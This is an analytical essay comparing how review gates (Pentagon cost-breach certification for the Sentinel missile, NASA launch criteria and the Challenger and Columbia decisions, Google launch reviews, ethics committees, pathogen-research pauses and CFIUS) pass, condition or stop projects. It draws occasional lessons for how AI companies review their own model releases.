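Sentinel is the Air Force's replacement for the Minuteman III nuclear missile. The Pentagon approved it for full development in September 2020, at an expected cost of about $77.7 billion. On 18 January 2024 the Air Force notified Congress of a critical breach.

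The Department of Defense announced that July that its review was complete and that William LaPlante, the under secretary in charge of acquisition, had certified that Sentinel met all five criteria. He also rescinded its approval for full development and told the Air Force to restructure it. A modified version of the programme was estimated to cost $140.9 billion, up 81%, and to be delayed by several years. Most of the cost growth came from the launch sites, and little from the missile.

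The Arms Control Association's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review* estimates the total at about $202 billion after adjusting for inflation. It also quotes John Garamendi, a Democratic congressman and critic of the programme, who regretted that the review had not asked whether the country needs land-based missiles at their current level. Under the certification criteria, reviewers must assess whether anything cheaper could meet the existing military requirement, but they don't have to assess the requirement itself.

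The restructuring did change the project. The Air Force had planned to reuse the 450 Minuteman silos, but in spring 2025 it decided that building new ones would cost less. Hadley (2026) reports in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* that the new plan requires a supplement to the environmental review the Air Force finished in 2023. The old silos were badly degraded, so the Air Force might have had to replace them even without the breach.

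Work continued while the programme had no milestone approval. In September 2026 the Air Force stacked an inert test missile upright and said flight tests would begin in 2027 (Stassis, 2026, *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*). In February, GAO had expected the first flight in March 2028, four years late (reported in The Washington Times, 2026). The missile should enter service in the early 2030s instead of 2029 (Losey, 2026, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*).

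Sentinel still has no new approval for full development. The Air Force promised a decision by the end of 2026, and on 5 December, 29 months after the certification, Wolfe (2026) reported in *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* that a decision was close. In stage-gate terms, Sentinel received a waiver with conditions and then a partial hold, which restricted new contracts but let much of the work continue.

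### Who signs the waiver

Exceeding the percentage thresholds guarantees a review, but whether a programme stops depends on the certification, and the Pentagon certifies its own programmes. LaPlante led the Sentinel review and was also responsible for the programme's milestone decisions. A department that asked for a weapon and has defended its budget for years will seldom find the weapon inessential. Escalation of commitment may strengthen this tendency, but a department could reach the same conclusion without it.

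The criteria make certifying even easier, because most of them concern how much the military needs the weapon, which an overrun doesn't change. The cost criterion requires only that the new estimate be reasonable, and a higher estimate is often easier to defend than the one the programme has just exceeded. The hardest criterion to meet is probably the comparison with programmes that would lose money, because it makes parts of the military compete for funding.

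Rigorous reviews could still certify most programs, because once the government has paid for development, finishing an expensive weapon can be better value than starting again. The outcome probably also depends heavily on whether the department has an alternative. When the department ended the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter in 2008, the Army secretary said the Army would look for another way to fill the need. LaPlante found that there was no alternative to Sentinel.

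The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, proposes in *How Congress Can Improve Oversight of Weapons Programs Acquisition* that programmes with several critical breaches should need congressional approval to continue. That would take the waiver away from the department that benefits from it, although members of Congress whose districts build the weapon would also have reasons to grant it.

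An AI company that judges its own safeguards is in the same position as the Pentagon, so crossing a capability threshold may trigger a review without stopping the model.

### British project ratings

The British government reviews its largest projects without an automatic trigger. For years its Infrastructure and Projects Authority rated each one by colour, with red meaning that successful delivery appeared to be unachievable. Roughly one in ten of 244 projects was rated red in the authority's July 2023 annual report. The rating was advisory, and no law required ministers to end a red project or to sign anything to keep it going.

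High Speed 2, a new railway, shows that the ratings and the decisions were only loosely connected. The 2023 report rated two sections red, from London to Birmingham and from Birmingham to Crewe. In October of that year the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, cancelled the second along with the rest of the line to Manchester, and kept the first. He blamed rising costs and the fall in business travel since the pandemic. The red rating decided neither outcome. One railway can't show how often red projects are cancelled, but it does show that a minister can leave a red rating unanswered. Under the American law, by contrast, the Secretary of Defense must give Congress a reasoned certification by a deadline or end the programme.

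### Restructuring and deterrence

Defenders of the Nunn-McCurdy Act can object that terminations are the wrong measure of its effect. Representative David McCurdy expected the prospect of a bad reaction from Congress or the public to make senior officials ask whether a programme was still worth its new price. The original law was a reporting requirement, and the duty to restructure came later. Under the current rules, most programmes with a critical breach lose their milestone approval and have to change, so the law may affect programmes far more often than the 7.5% termination rate suggests. It is unknown how much of the restructuring would have happened anyway.

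The law may also prevent some breaches. Around 2010 the military's Joint Staff began reviewing some programmes once their costs were 10% above the current estimate or 25% above the original, so that managers could act before costs reached the legal limits. Pentagon officials told the Congressional Research Service that leaders sometimes cut a programme's costs or scope when a breach looks likely. Breaches fell from about six a year in 2007–2010 to about two a year in 2011–2015. But the Congressional Research Service lists several other possible causes, including tighter budgets, fewer new programmes and better cost estimating, and notes that few analysts credit the Act.

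A programme can avoid a breach without controlling its costs. The Marine Corps reportedly cut a planned purchase of AH-1Z attack helicopters from 105 to 58 to stay under the critical limit. This tactic won't work for every programme, because cutting an order lowers the unit cost only if the cancelled units would have cost more than average.

The trigger also often comes late. Of the 37 breaches between 2007 and 2015, 20 happened after production had begun, when there is less left to redesign or save. Senator John Tower objected in 1981 that the reports were like "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks."

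If the law were a strong deterrent, programmes should start with more realistic cost estimates, since a low estimate makes a later breach more likely. But in 2008 GAO found that the Pentagon often underestimated development costs at the start, in some cases by 30 to 40%. A low estimate helps a programme win approval, and the breach may come five or ten years later, when other people are in charge. The 2009 reforms and better estimating may have helped, but GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the department was still struggling to deliver weapons quickly and within budget, with milestones slipping on some of its most expensive programmes.

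## Launch reviews for rockets and software

Launch teams routinely stop rockets for crossing a numerical limit, whereas the Pentagon rarely ends a weapons programme for doing so. About one countdown in three at Cape Canaveral ends without a launch, but nearly all of those rockets fly later, often within days.

### Two gates before a launch

A crewed NASA mission has to pass two different gates. One is the flight readiness review, usually held a week or two before launch, where senior managers hear from engineering teams and contractors and decide whether the vehicle is fit to fly. This takes judgement because every rocket has known faults and someone must decide which are acceptable.

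Launch commit criteria are limits, mostly numerical, that the launch team checks during the countdown. Local 10's *NASA Artemis II* (2026) gives some of the weather limits for the crewed flight around the Moon. The launch director could keep the rocket off the pad if the forecast showed more than a 10% chance of lightning or a 5% chance of hail. Crews couldn't start fuelling if the average temperature over 24 hours was below 41.4°F.

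Rockets launching from Cape Canaveral must also satisfy ten rules on lightning. According to Space Launch Delta 45's *Launch Forecast FAQs*, military weather officers check conditions against these rules and report violations, so the checks aren't done by the company that wants to launch. The Washington Examiner's *The space weather experts who give the go-ahead on when to launch* links the strict rules to an earlier accident, in which a rocket carrying a Navy satellite triggered a lightning strike and broke up.

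The two gates overlap slightly. Staton, Cates and colleagues divide the Space Shuttle's 72-hour countdown into seven phases in *Use of DES Modeling for Determining Launch Availability for SLS*. In two of these phases, a team of managers met, first to decide whether to fuel the vehicle and later to decide whether to commit to launch.

### How often countdowns stop

A scrub is a delay of at least a day that begins during a countdown. Staton and colleagues count 120 scrubs across the Shuttle's 135 flights between 1981 and 2011. Another 56 launches left late but still on the planned day.

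| Record | Attempts | Launches | Attempts that ended in a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle, 1981–2011 | 255 | 135 | 53% |
| All rockets, Cape Canaveral and Kennedy, 1988–2013 | 779 | 522 | 67% |

The second row comes from Maier's (2015) *Weather Delays on Space Launch and Recovery Operations* and includes the 110 Shuttle flights of those years. If those flights were scrubbed at the Shuttle's average rate, the other rockets launched in roughly 72% of their countdowns. The rate doesn't seem to have changed much since. A launch weather officer says in FOX Weather's *Forecasting for a rocket launch begins months before liftoff* that about two attempts in three go on time.

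The Shuttle's record looks worse when measured against original launch dates than by launch attempts. The Associated Press found in a 2007 analysis, carried by CBS News, that only 47 of 118 Shuttle missions (40%) had launched on the day first scheduled. Cates found in *Space Shuttle Launch Probability Analysis* that nearly half of launches needed more than one attempt, so slightly over half flew on the first. According to *The History of Shuttle Launch Delays*, NASA counts a scrub only after it has fuelled the Shuttle, so its total excludes launches postponed weeks in advance.

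Technical faults caused more than half of the Shuttle delays in the Associated Press analysis, and weather caused about a third. Weather accounts for a larger share when the count covers all rockets. Maier, in *Weather Impacts on Space Launch Operations at the United States Eastern Range*, examined 406 launch attempts from October 1988 onwards. Of the 140 that did not end in a launch, weather put off 72, about half, by a day or more. Winters (2015), in *Space Weather Support to Launch*, gives nearly the same share for 1988 to mid-2015.

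### Short holds and very few cancellations

A Shuttle delay caused by weather had a 67% chance of lasting one day, according to Staton and colleagues, while delays caused by hardware faults tended to last longer. CBS News' *NASA's Diary Of Delays* includes a 1999 mission that left almost a year late.

Short holds can also follow one another. Winters describes a launch from Kodiak, Alaska, in September 2001 that was stopped on four consecutive days by high winds, a broken radar, thick cloud and a solar flare. After the flare, the launch team waited five days to protect sensitive flight electronics, and the rocket launched on 29 September, eight days after the first attempt. In August 2025 a Falcon 9 carrying Amazon satellites launched on its fifth scheduled day, after two technical problems and two days of bad weather. Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX launches Amazon's Project Kuiper satellites on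 fifth scheduled attempt* (2025) reports that weather at the booster's planned landing site caused one of those delays.

Faults in new rockets take longer to resolve. Artemis II's first launch window opened on 6 February 2026 (DW, 2026). A hydrogen leak delayed the flight to March, and a helium problem then delayed it to a window opening on 1 April (Astronomy, *Artemis 2 inches closer to launch after helium fix*).

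A customer, the US Space Force, imposed the longest recent hold. United Launch Alliance's Vulcan rocket had a fault in a solid booster on two of its first four flights, the second time in February 2026. Both flights reached orbit. The Space Force cleared Vulcan to launch its satellites after the first fault but stopped using the rocket for them after the second (*US Space Force pauses national security launches on ULA Vulcan rocket*). In late October the company announced that it planned to return Vulcan to flight in mid-November, nine months after the second fault (Spaceflight Now, *United Launch Alliance announces mid-November return to flight for Vulcan rocket*, 2026).

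Cancellations are much rarer. The contents list of *Space Shuttle Missions Summary* (Legler and Bennett, 2011) has 136 missions, and only one, 51-E, has no launch date. NASA cancelled it in 1985 over a problem with its satellite. The list leaves out flights that NASA dropped during planning, but it suggests that missions that reached the launch pad almost always flew.

NASA plans for launch delays. In an early proposal for its current Moon rocket, the target was a 60% chance of launching on the planned day, 89% within ten days and 95% within thirty. The designers assumed that the gate would often delay the rocket, but rarely for more than thirty days.

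Launch teams can be strict because a scrub costs little compared with a lost rocket. Maier puts the launch services for the 266 flights at about $49 billion, or $184 million each, and the 116 weather delays at more than $40 million, or about $350,000 each. A weather delay cost about 0.2% of the price of a launch. None of the 266 launches failed because of weather. Some of the scrubs were probably unnecessary, and *Striking A Balance Between Safety and Scrubs* (Kohn-Rich, Cashin and Cates) attributes some of those to old sensors and methods. But stopping a sound rocket usually delays it by only a day or two, whereas a company that kills a sound product loses it for good.

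### Challenger

NASA postponed Challenger's last flight three times and scrubbed it once before launching it on 28 January 1986, according to the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident. None of these delays was for the fault that destroyed the Shuttle 73 seconds after launch and killed its seven astronauts.

The Commission traced the accident to a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the booster's segments, and the rubber sprang into place more slowly in cold weather. Hot gas escaped through the joint and burned into the fuel tank.

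Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had raised this in a conference call with NASA the night before. They recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch, which had also had some of the worst O-ring damage. The forecast was far colder. NASA's booster managers disputed the evidence, and one complained that Thiokol was trying to invent a new launch commit criterion on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled their engineers and recommended launching.

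The managers were partly right about the criteria. The Space Review's *Weather and launch failures* notes that the Shuttle had no clear temperature limits for launch. A temperature limit for the O-rings would have stopped the countdown without an argument, but nobody had written one, so managers had to use their judgement.

The Commission also found that the two sides had erred by comparing the temperatures of only the flights with O-ring damage. Those flights showed no obvious pattern because one warm launch had damage too. When the Commission added the flights without damage, the pattern was plain. O-rings had suffered heat damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below.

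At a normal flight readiness review, contractors had to show that their hardware was safe. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, testified that on this occasion the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that a launch was unsafe. They had too little data to prove either, which under the usual rule would have been a reason to wait.

By the time Challenger launched in 1986, NASA had known about O-ring damage for years. The design allowed for none, but the second Shuttle flight, in 1981, came back with an eroded ring. Because the joint still held, managers treated erosion as acceptable up to a margin, and later damage looked normal because it resembled earlier damage. After a worse case in 1985, NASA's booster project formally made the problem a launch constraint. Its manager then waived the constraint for every later flight, including Challenger's. The senior officials who gave the final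 approval did not know this history, or that the booster's manufacturer, Thiokol, had originally recommended against launching.

### Columbia

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck its left wing. The Shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found a similar history. The Shuttle's specifications did not allow the tank to shed debris that could hit the vehicle, but foam had come off on 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had usable pictures. As Shuttles kept landing safely, NASA increasingly saw foam loss as a maintenance problem rather than a danger.

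NASA had a clear warning in October 2002, when foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster on another Shuttle. At the next flight readiness review, managers accepted an argument that the tank was safe to fly and that the risk had not increased. They asked for an analysis of the cause, but its deadline slipped until after Columbia's mission, and two more Shuttles, the second of them Columbia, launched before it was due.

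Engineers who worried about the wing during the flight asked for pictures of it from military satellites or telescopes, but managers didn't pursue the request. The Board concluded that the engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had in 1986.

Schedule pressure made stopping launches more disruptive. NASA had promised to finish the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and Staton and colleagues mention that in January 2003 it began using a simulation to estimate its chances. Treating the foam as a serious anomaly would have meant solving the problem before the next launch, which could have made NASA miss the deadline.

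The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger decision, calls this process the normalisation of deviance. Each waiver makes the next one easier because people come to regard the accepted fault as normal. In Legler and Bennett, the former NASA flight director Christopher Kraft blames both the Challenger and Columbia accidents on mismanagement. NASA launched no Shuttles for 32 months after Challenger and almost 30 months after Columbia, much longer than any hold the reviews had imposed.

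An AI company could fall into the same pattern if it releases a model with a known gap in its safeguards and no harm follows. The lack of harm is weak evidence that the gap is safe, especially if that kind of harm is rare. A numerical threshold helps only if someone has chosen the right thing to measure beforehand. The Shuttle's launch commit criteria, for example, stopped launches for winds and clouds but did not cover the temperature of the booster joints.

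### Google's launch review

Software companies make similar launch decisions far more often. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* defines a launch as any new code that makes a visible change to an application, and reports that the company sometimes performs up to 70 a week. In 2004, Google set up a small full-time team to review launches and approve those it judged safe.

The reviewers work from a checklist. Google's *Launch Coordination Checklist*, from about 2005, includes questions about what happens when a machine fails and whether the team has tested the service under heavy load. The checklist grew so long that at one point adding a question required a vice president's approval. Each question now has to be justified, ideally by an earlier launch that went wrong because nobody asked it.

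Over three and a half years, one reviewer took 350 launches through the checklist, about two a week. Google estimates that the whole team, which averaged five people, handled more than 1,500. To keep up, the team gave an almost trivial review to low-risk launches, such as a feature that needed no new server program and added less than 10% to traffic. By 2008 these made up 30% of the total. Google later turned the checklist into a self-service tool (Kirsch, 2017, *Reliable Launches at Scale*).

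Google's account doesn't include the number of launches the team blocked or changed, but it does describe the reviewers' mixed incentives. Their group was responsible for keeping Google's services running, which gave them a reason to be cautious, but their job was also to speed up launches. When a product team cut corners to launch sooner, the reviewers had to tell those affected what might go wrong. This suggests conditional passes and waivers were more common than refusals.

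The account also warns that engineers tend to bypass reviews they find too burdensome, especially near a deadline. By 2009, the difficulty of launching a small service at Google was legendary within the company. A strict gate can therefore become ineffective if teams can bypass it.

Much of the protection in software launches comes after the review. Google usually installs new software on a few machines first, watches them, and then extends it to more. If the new version causes problems, automated tools remove it. This turns one launch decision into a series of small gates, each based on evidence from real use. A fault caught early affects few users and can be undone quickly. This works only for changes that can be reversed, so it does not apply to a rocket launch.

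### Online experiments

Large websites use the same method, called a controlled online experiment or A/B test, to decide whether to keep a change. The company shows the new version to a random group of users and the old version to another, then compares the two on a measure it chose in advance, such as sales or repeat visits.

Most changes fail this test. Ron Kohavi, who ran experimentation at Microsoft, reported with colleagues in *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (2009) that about a third of the ideas tested there improved the measure they were meant to improve. Another third made no significant difference, and the remaining third made it worse. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, collected rates from several companies:

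| Company or product | Experiments that improved the target measure |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% |
| Bing | 15% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% |
| Airbnb search | 8% |

The lower rates come from products that companies had already spent years improving, which left fewer easy gains. Companies also define success differently, so the ranking of their rates means little.

Even some of the apparent successes are false. Suppose a company tests 1,000 changes and 80 of them truly help, as an 8% success rate might suggest. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement (80% power), the company will find 64 of those. If the other 920 have no effect, about 2.5% of them, or 23, will look like significant improvements by chance under the usual standard. So 23 of the 87 apparent successes, or 26%, would be false.

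Teams usually switch off a change that doesn't help, then revise or drop it. Some neutral changes go ahead anyway, for example because they make the code easier to maintain. Jim Manzi's book *Uncontrolled* (2012) says that Google ran about 12,000 randomised experiments in 2009 and that about 10% led to business changes.

These experiments are probably the most binding gate that companies run on themselves. Teams build each change expecting it to help, so many of the failures would have gone live without the test. As in drug trials, the evidence comes from real users and a measure chosen beforehand. Stopping also loses little work, because a team that drops one change can test another the following week, whereas an AI company that withholds a model gives up the product of months of work. But the measure is usually commercial, so a feature that harmed users but raised sales could pass easily.

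### Approval by people outside the team

Many companies also require someone outside the development team, such as a manager or a change advisory board, to approve software changes before release. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group now owned by Google, has surveyed thousands of technology workers about such practices. *Accelerate* (2018), by DORA's founders Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reports that teams needing outside approval released changes less often, took longer to release them and recovered more slowly from failures. Their changes failed just as often as other teams'. The book concludes that outside approval was worse than no approval process at all.

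DORA's 2019 report found that organisations with a heavyweight approval process were 2.6 times as likely to be among the low performers. DORA's preferred explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier and harder to fix. Reviewers far from the code are also unlikely to spot a subtle fault. DORA recommends review by a colleague on the same team, along with automated tests.

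These are correlations between survey answers. Some companies may have added outside approval after serious failures, which would make the approval look worse than it is. The surveys also cover routine changes that a team can reverse in minutes, and measure outages and speed rather than harm to people outside the company. The finding is a good argument against sending every change to a committee, but a weak one against an outside check on a few decisions that would be hard to undo.

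### Microsoft's reviews of sensitive AI uses

Microsoft has a separate review for that smaller group of decisions. Since 2019, its staff have had to refer an AI project to a central team if its foreseeable use could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The company's first *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) records more than 900 submissions since then, about 300 of them in 2023. Nearly 70% of the 2023 cases involved generative AI.

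The report doesn't break the cases down by outcome, so the count doesn't give a kill rate. Microsoft has described a few decisions individually. It refused to supply facial recognition to a Californian police force that wanted to use it in officers' cars and body cameras, because the technology would have misidentified women and minorities too often. It released Custom Neural Voice, which imitates a person's voice, but only to customers it approved and for uses it defined in advance. The refusal was a kill, at least for that customer, and the voice product was a conditional pass. Microsoft chose which cases to publish, and a company is more likely to describe reviews that made a difference than reviews that didn't.

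## Ethics, biosafety and security reviews: gates that attach conditions

Microsoft hasn't published the outcomes of most of its reviews of sensitive AI uses. Three older types of review, also used to judge whether a project is too dangerous rather than whether it will be profitable, are better documented. Ethics committees protect research participants, a US government panel has examined experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and another US committee checks whether foreign investments threaten national security.

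### Research ethics committees

Scientists normally need approval from an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, to run a study on people. The committee considers whether the risks to participants are reasonable and whether participants will understand what they are agreeing to.

In Britain, a committee that meets to review an application for the first time can make four decisions. These are the shares for 2015:

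| Committee's decision | Stage-gate equivalent | Share of applications |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable opinion | Pass | 5% |
| Favourable opinion with minor amendments | Conditional pass | 19% |
| Provisional opinion, with a final decision after the researchers reply | Hold | 71% |
| Unfavourable opinion | Kill | 5% |

Committees rejected one application in twenty and accepted the same share exactly as submitted. The other 90% came back with questions or conditions.

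That 90% probably overstates how many studies the committees changed, because researchers can sometimes answer a committee's question without altering the study. The 5% may understate rejections, because it covers only the first review, and committees may later have rejected some of the applications they sent back.

British committees issued provisional opinions about eight times as often as the FDA puts new drug trials on hold. This is probably partly because a drug trial can start unless the FDA objects, while a study needs an ethics committee's approval, so a single unanswered question is enough to delay it. Delays from provisional opinions should also be shorter than FDA holds, since the Health Research Authority's *Research Ethics Committee review* sets a target of 60 days from receiving a valid application to sharing the outcome.

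### The 2014 pause on virus research

Some virologists alter viruses to learn which genetic changes would let them spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters of this work, known as gain-of-function research, say it helps health authorities recognise dangerous changes when they appear in nature. Critics fear that an infected laboratory worker could start a pandemic.

On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped releasing new money for certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses while it assessed the risks and benefits. *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), a notice from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, gives recent safety incidents at federal laboratories as the reason. Among projects already under way, the government stopped those it funded by contract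 and asked researchers with grants to pause voluntarily, according to a document from ASPR, the health department's emergency preparedness agency.

The US pause on funding high-risk virus research stopped 21 projects, and NIH later exempted 10 of them (48%) after reviewing them individually, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, after 38 months.

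Two of the projects had already passed the ordinary gate, scientific peer review, in 2013 and received funding. The pause put their gain-of-function experiments on hold, but the researchers kept their grants, and the money for those experiments went to other research under the same awards. The pause therefore probably harmed them less than a count of 21 stopped projects suggests.

### Four reviews in seven years

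A new review system replaced the pause. Agencies had to refer a proposal to a health department panel if they "reasonably anticipated" that the work would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, meaning a germ that could cause a pandemic and that scientists had made more contagious or deadly. The panel advised the agency on whether to fund the work.

The panel reviewed four projects before a new policy replaced the system in 2026. ASPR's *Research Reviews* gives the results:

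| Year referred | Projects | Panel's finding | What the funding agency did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 | Acceptable with changes | Released the money in 2019 |
| 2019 | 1 | Dangerous part not acceptable as proposed | Funded only the rest of the project |
| 2024 | 1 | Dangerous part not acceptable as proposed | Funded none of it |

None of the four projects passed unchanged. Three continued in some form, and one ended. The two that the panel accepted had passed peer review in 2013, so their experiments had been on hold for more than four years. Funding for one of these two ended in August 2020.

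Critics had thought the criteria too easy to meet. One criterion was that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch pointed out in 2017 that some questions can be answered only by a dangerous experiment, so a researcher could meet this criterion by choosing such a question. The panel found no equally effective, safer alternative for either of the two projects it accepted. As in the Pentagon's review of the Sentinel missile, whoever defines a project's purpose largely decides whether an alternative exists.

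But the panel's rejections affected few projects because agencies referred so few to it. The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* reported in 2023 that the panel had received only three referrals, all from NIH, and that its recommendations were not binding. GAO found that the policy's phrase "reasonably anticipated" left room for "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations". Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds* reports GAO's conclusion that HHS could not be sure it was reviewing every proposal it should.

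The department had still not adopted a standard definition by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Nobody has published the number of proposals that agencies considered but did not refer. The panel's record of two rejections in four therefore can't be used as a rejection rate for dangerous virus research in general.

### The 2025 suspension and the 2026 policy

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research". NIH announced in June that it would end funding for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest. In July it suspended funding for 40 experiments. Reason (2025) reports that even critics of gain-of-function research objected to the list because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for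 research on tuberculosis and HIV, found that at least 22 tuberculosis awards were affected. NIH's deputy director had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

A permanent policy followed in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that is likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily, if the result could seriously harm society. An independent body must review research that might fall under the ban, and should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. The body reviews a plan for changing the experiments so that they stay outside the ban, so the system is set up for many projects to pass with conditions.

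The policy is also meant to fix the referral problem. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposal falls into either category, and the review body may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. A researcher or institution that answers falsely can lose its federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. But the ban still depends on someone judging what counts as serious harm. Lipsitch, quoted in Reardon (2026), *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, thinks agencies could apply the policy too permissively or too restrictively. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy's purpose is to discourage infectious disease research in general.

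The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance and the review body is in place. The policy's 2026 deadlines were 17 November for the guidance and 18 October for the review body. ASPR has said that a federally funded research centre will administer the body, but has posted no reviews from it.

The two blanket stops covered 61 projects, while the case-by-case panel examined four. The White House imposed both stops, and they applied to whole categories of research, including projects that funders had already approved. They were also less precise than case-by-case review. Almost half of the projects paused in 2014 later received exemptions, and critics on both sides of the debate thought the 2025 list included low-risk work. In the terms used for product gates, a category ban leads to fewer commission errors (bad projects continued) but more omission errors (good projects stopped).

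### Foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign takeovers, investments and some property purchases for risks to national security. The Treasury chairs it, and its members include the departments of Defense, State and Justice. Most filings are voluntary, but buyers have a reason to file because a deal that clears the review normally can't be reopened.

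A full filing, called a notice, starts a review of up to 45 days. If the committee needs more time, it can open an investigation of up to 45 more. It clears the deal if it finds no unresolved risk, or if the companies accept a mitigation agreement that resolves the risk. If no agreement would be enough, it can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly. The companies can avoid a presidential decision by withdrawing the notice and abandoning the deal.

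The CFIUS annual report for 2025 covers 207 notices, of which 114 (55%) went to investigation. Companies withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them, usually to gain time to consider the committee's terms. The last column of this table excludes those 51 because they had not reached a final outcome.

| Outcome of notices filed in 2025 | Notices | Share of all 207 | Share of the 156 with a final outcome |
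|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared without a mitigation agreement | 129 | 62.3% | 82.7% |
| Cleared with a mitigation agreement | 15 | 7.2% | 9.6% |
| Abandoned over security concerns | 7 | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Abandoned for commercial reasons | 3 | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Blocked by the president | 2 | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Withdrawn and filed again | 51 | 24.6% | – |

The figure of 129 comes from subtracting the other outcomes from the total, as CFIUS doesn't publish it. CFIUS also rejected three notices for reasons such as missing information, so the figure could be up to three too high.

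Of the 156 deals that reached a final outcome, security review stopped or attached conditions to at least 24 (15%). Fifteen of those 24 (62%) went ahead under mitigation agreements, companies abandoned seven over security concerns, and the president blocked two (1.3% of the 156). Companies thus ended most of the deals that stopped for security reasons, much as sponsors withdrew most of the drugs that Health Canada would have refused.

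The 15% also leaves out delay. The median investigated case took 91 days, but the count restarts when parties withdraw and refile, so some deals waited much longer. Chinese investors filed the most notices in 2025, with 33, but were not among the top three nationalities when CFIUS counted each deal once. This suggests they had to refile the same deal more often than others did.

Companies can also file a declaration, a shorter form that CFIUS must answer within 30 days. In 2025 it cleared 92 of the 140 declarations and asked for a full notice in 36 cases. Counting those 92 together with the 156 notices that had a final outcome, CFIUS cleared 89% of deals without a mitigation agreement and 6% with one.

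Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says the share of notices with mitigation stayed at 12% for a second year. That figure also includes measures attached to abandoned deals, temporary measures during reviews and the presidential orders, so the 7.2% in the table is the better estimate of conditional passes. The firm also reports a rise in deals abandoned over security concerns. Clifford Chance (2026), another law firm, thinks the long government shutdown in late 2025 probably increased withdrawals and refilings.

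From 2016 to 2025, companies filed 2,263 notices with CFIUS and withdrew 555 (25%), while presidents issued nine decisions (0.4%). Presidents issued none from 2021 to 2023 and four in 2024 and 2025, so the block rate depends partly on who is in office. A block may not be final. After a presidential order prohibited one deal in 2025, CFIUS reviewed it again, and the second review produced a mitigation agreement.

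### How usual is a conditional pass?

| Review | Passed as proposed | Changed or sent back | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| British ethics committees, first review, 2015 | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| US pathogen panel, 2017 system, four projects | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| CFIUS, 2025 notices with a final outcome | 82.7% | 9.6% | 7.7% |

When reviewers find a danger, they usually end up letting the project continue with changes. The exceptions are the blanket stops, which at first allowed no conditions. Conditional approval is still not the most common result at every gate, since most foreign investments pass without conditions and ethics committees usually put an application on hold before deciding on it.

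One reason these reviews attach conditions instead of refusing projects is that the danger often comes from one part of a project. If a foreign buyer would gain access to sensitive data, the company can keep the data on a separate network that only approved staff can use, and the buyer still gets most of what it wanted. No similar condition can fix a drug that doesn't work. Conditions are also easier to impose because people who have already invested in a project are likely to fight a refusal.

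The weakness of a conditional pass is that somebody has to keep checking that the conditions are met. At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions. It can inspect companies, require outside audits and impose penalties. An AI company that releases a risky model only to approved customers is giving itself a conditional pass, and may have no outsider checking that it keeps to those limits.

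### Rubber stamp or working review?

A low refusal rate is consistent with two opposite accounts of these gates. In the first, the review is a rubber stamp. Reviewers come from the same profession or government as the applicants, don't want to obstruct valuable work, and ask for small changes to show that they have done something. In the second, the review improves weak proposals and deters others, as American merger control did.

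The 24 deals that companies changed, dropped or lost in 2025 suggest that CFIUS review is more than a rubber stamp, since buyers do not usually give up an acquisition over a formality. Deals that companies never attempt may be the larger part of the effect, but their number is unknown. Because CFIUS must keep filings confidential, outsiders also have difficulty judging whether the 129 deals it cleared without an agreement were safe.

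The pathogen panel's refusal rate was not low, but agencies may have referred so few projects to it that the system as a whole was lenient. Scientists may also have proposed few such experiments, either because the work is rare or because the review put them off. There is some evidence that the 2014 pause delayed work without ending interest in it. When the pause ended, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier said he hoped to resubmit the approved bird flu experiments it had put on hold. But he is only one scientist, and his plan is not evidence about those who gave up.

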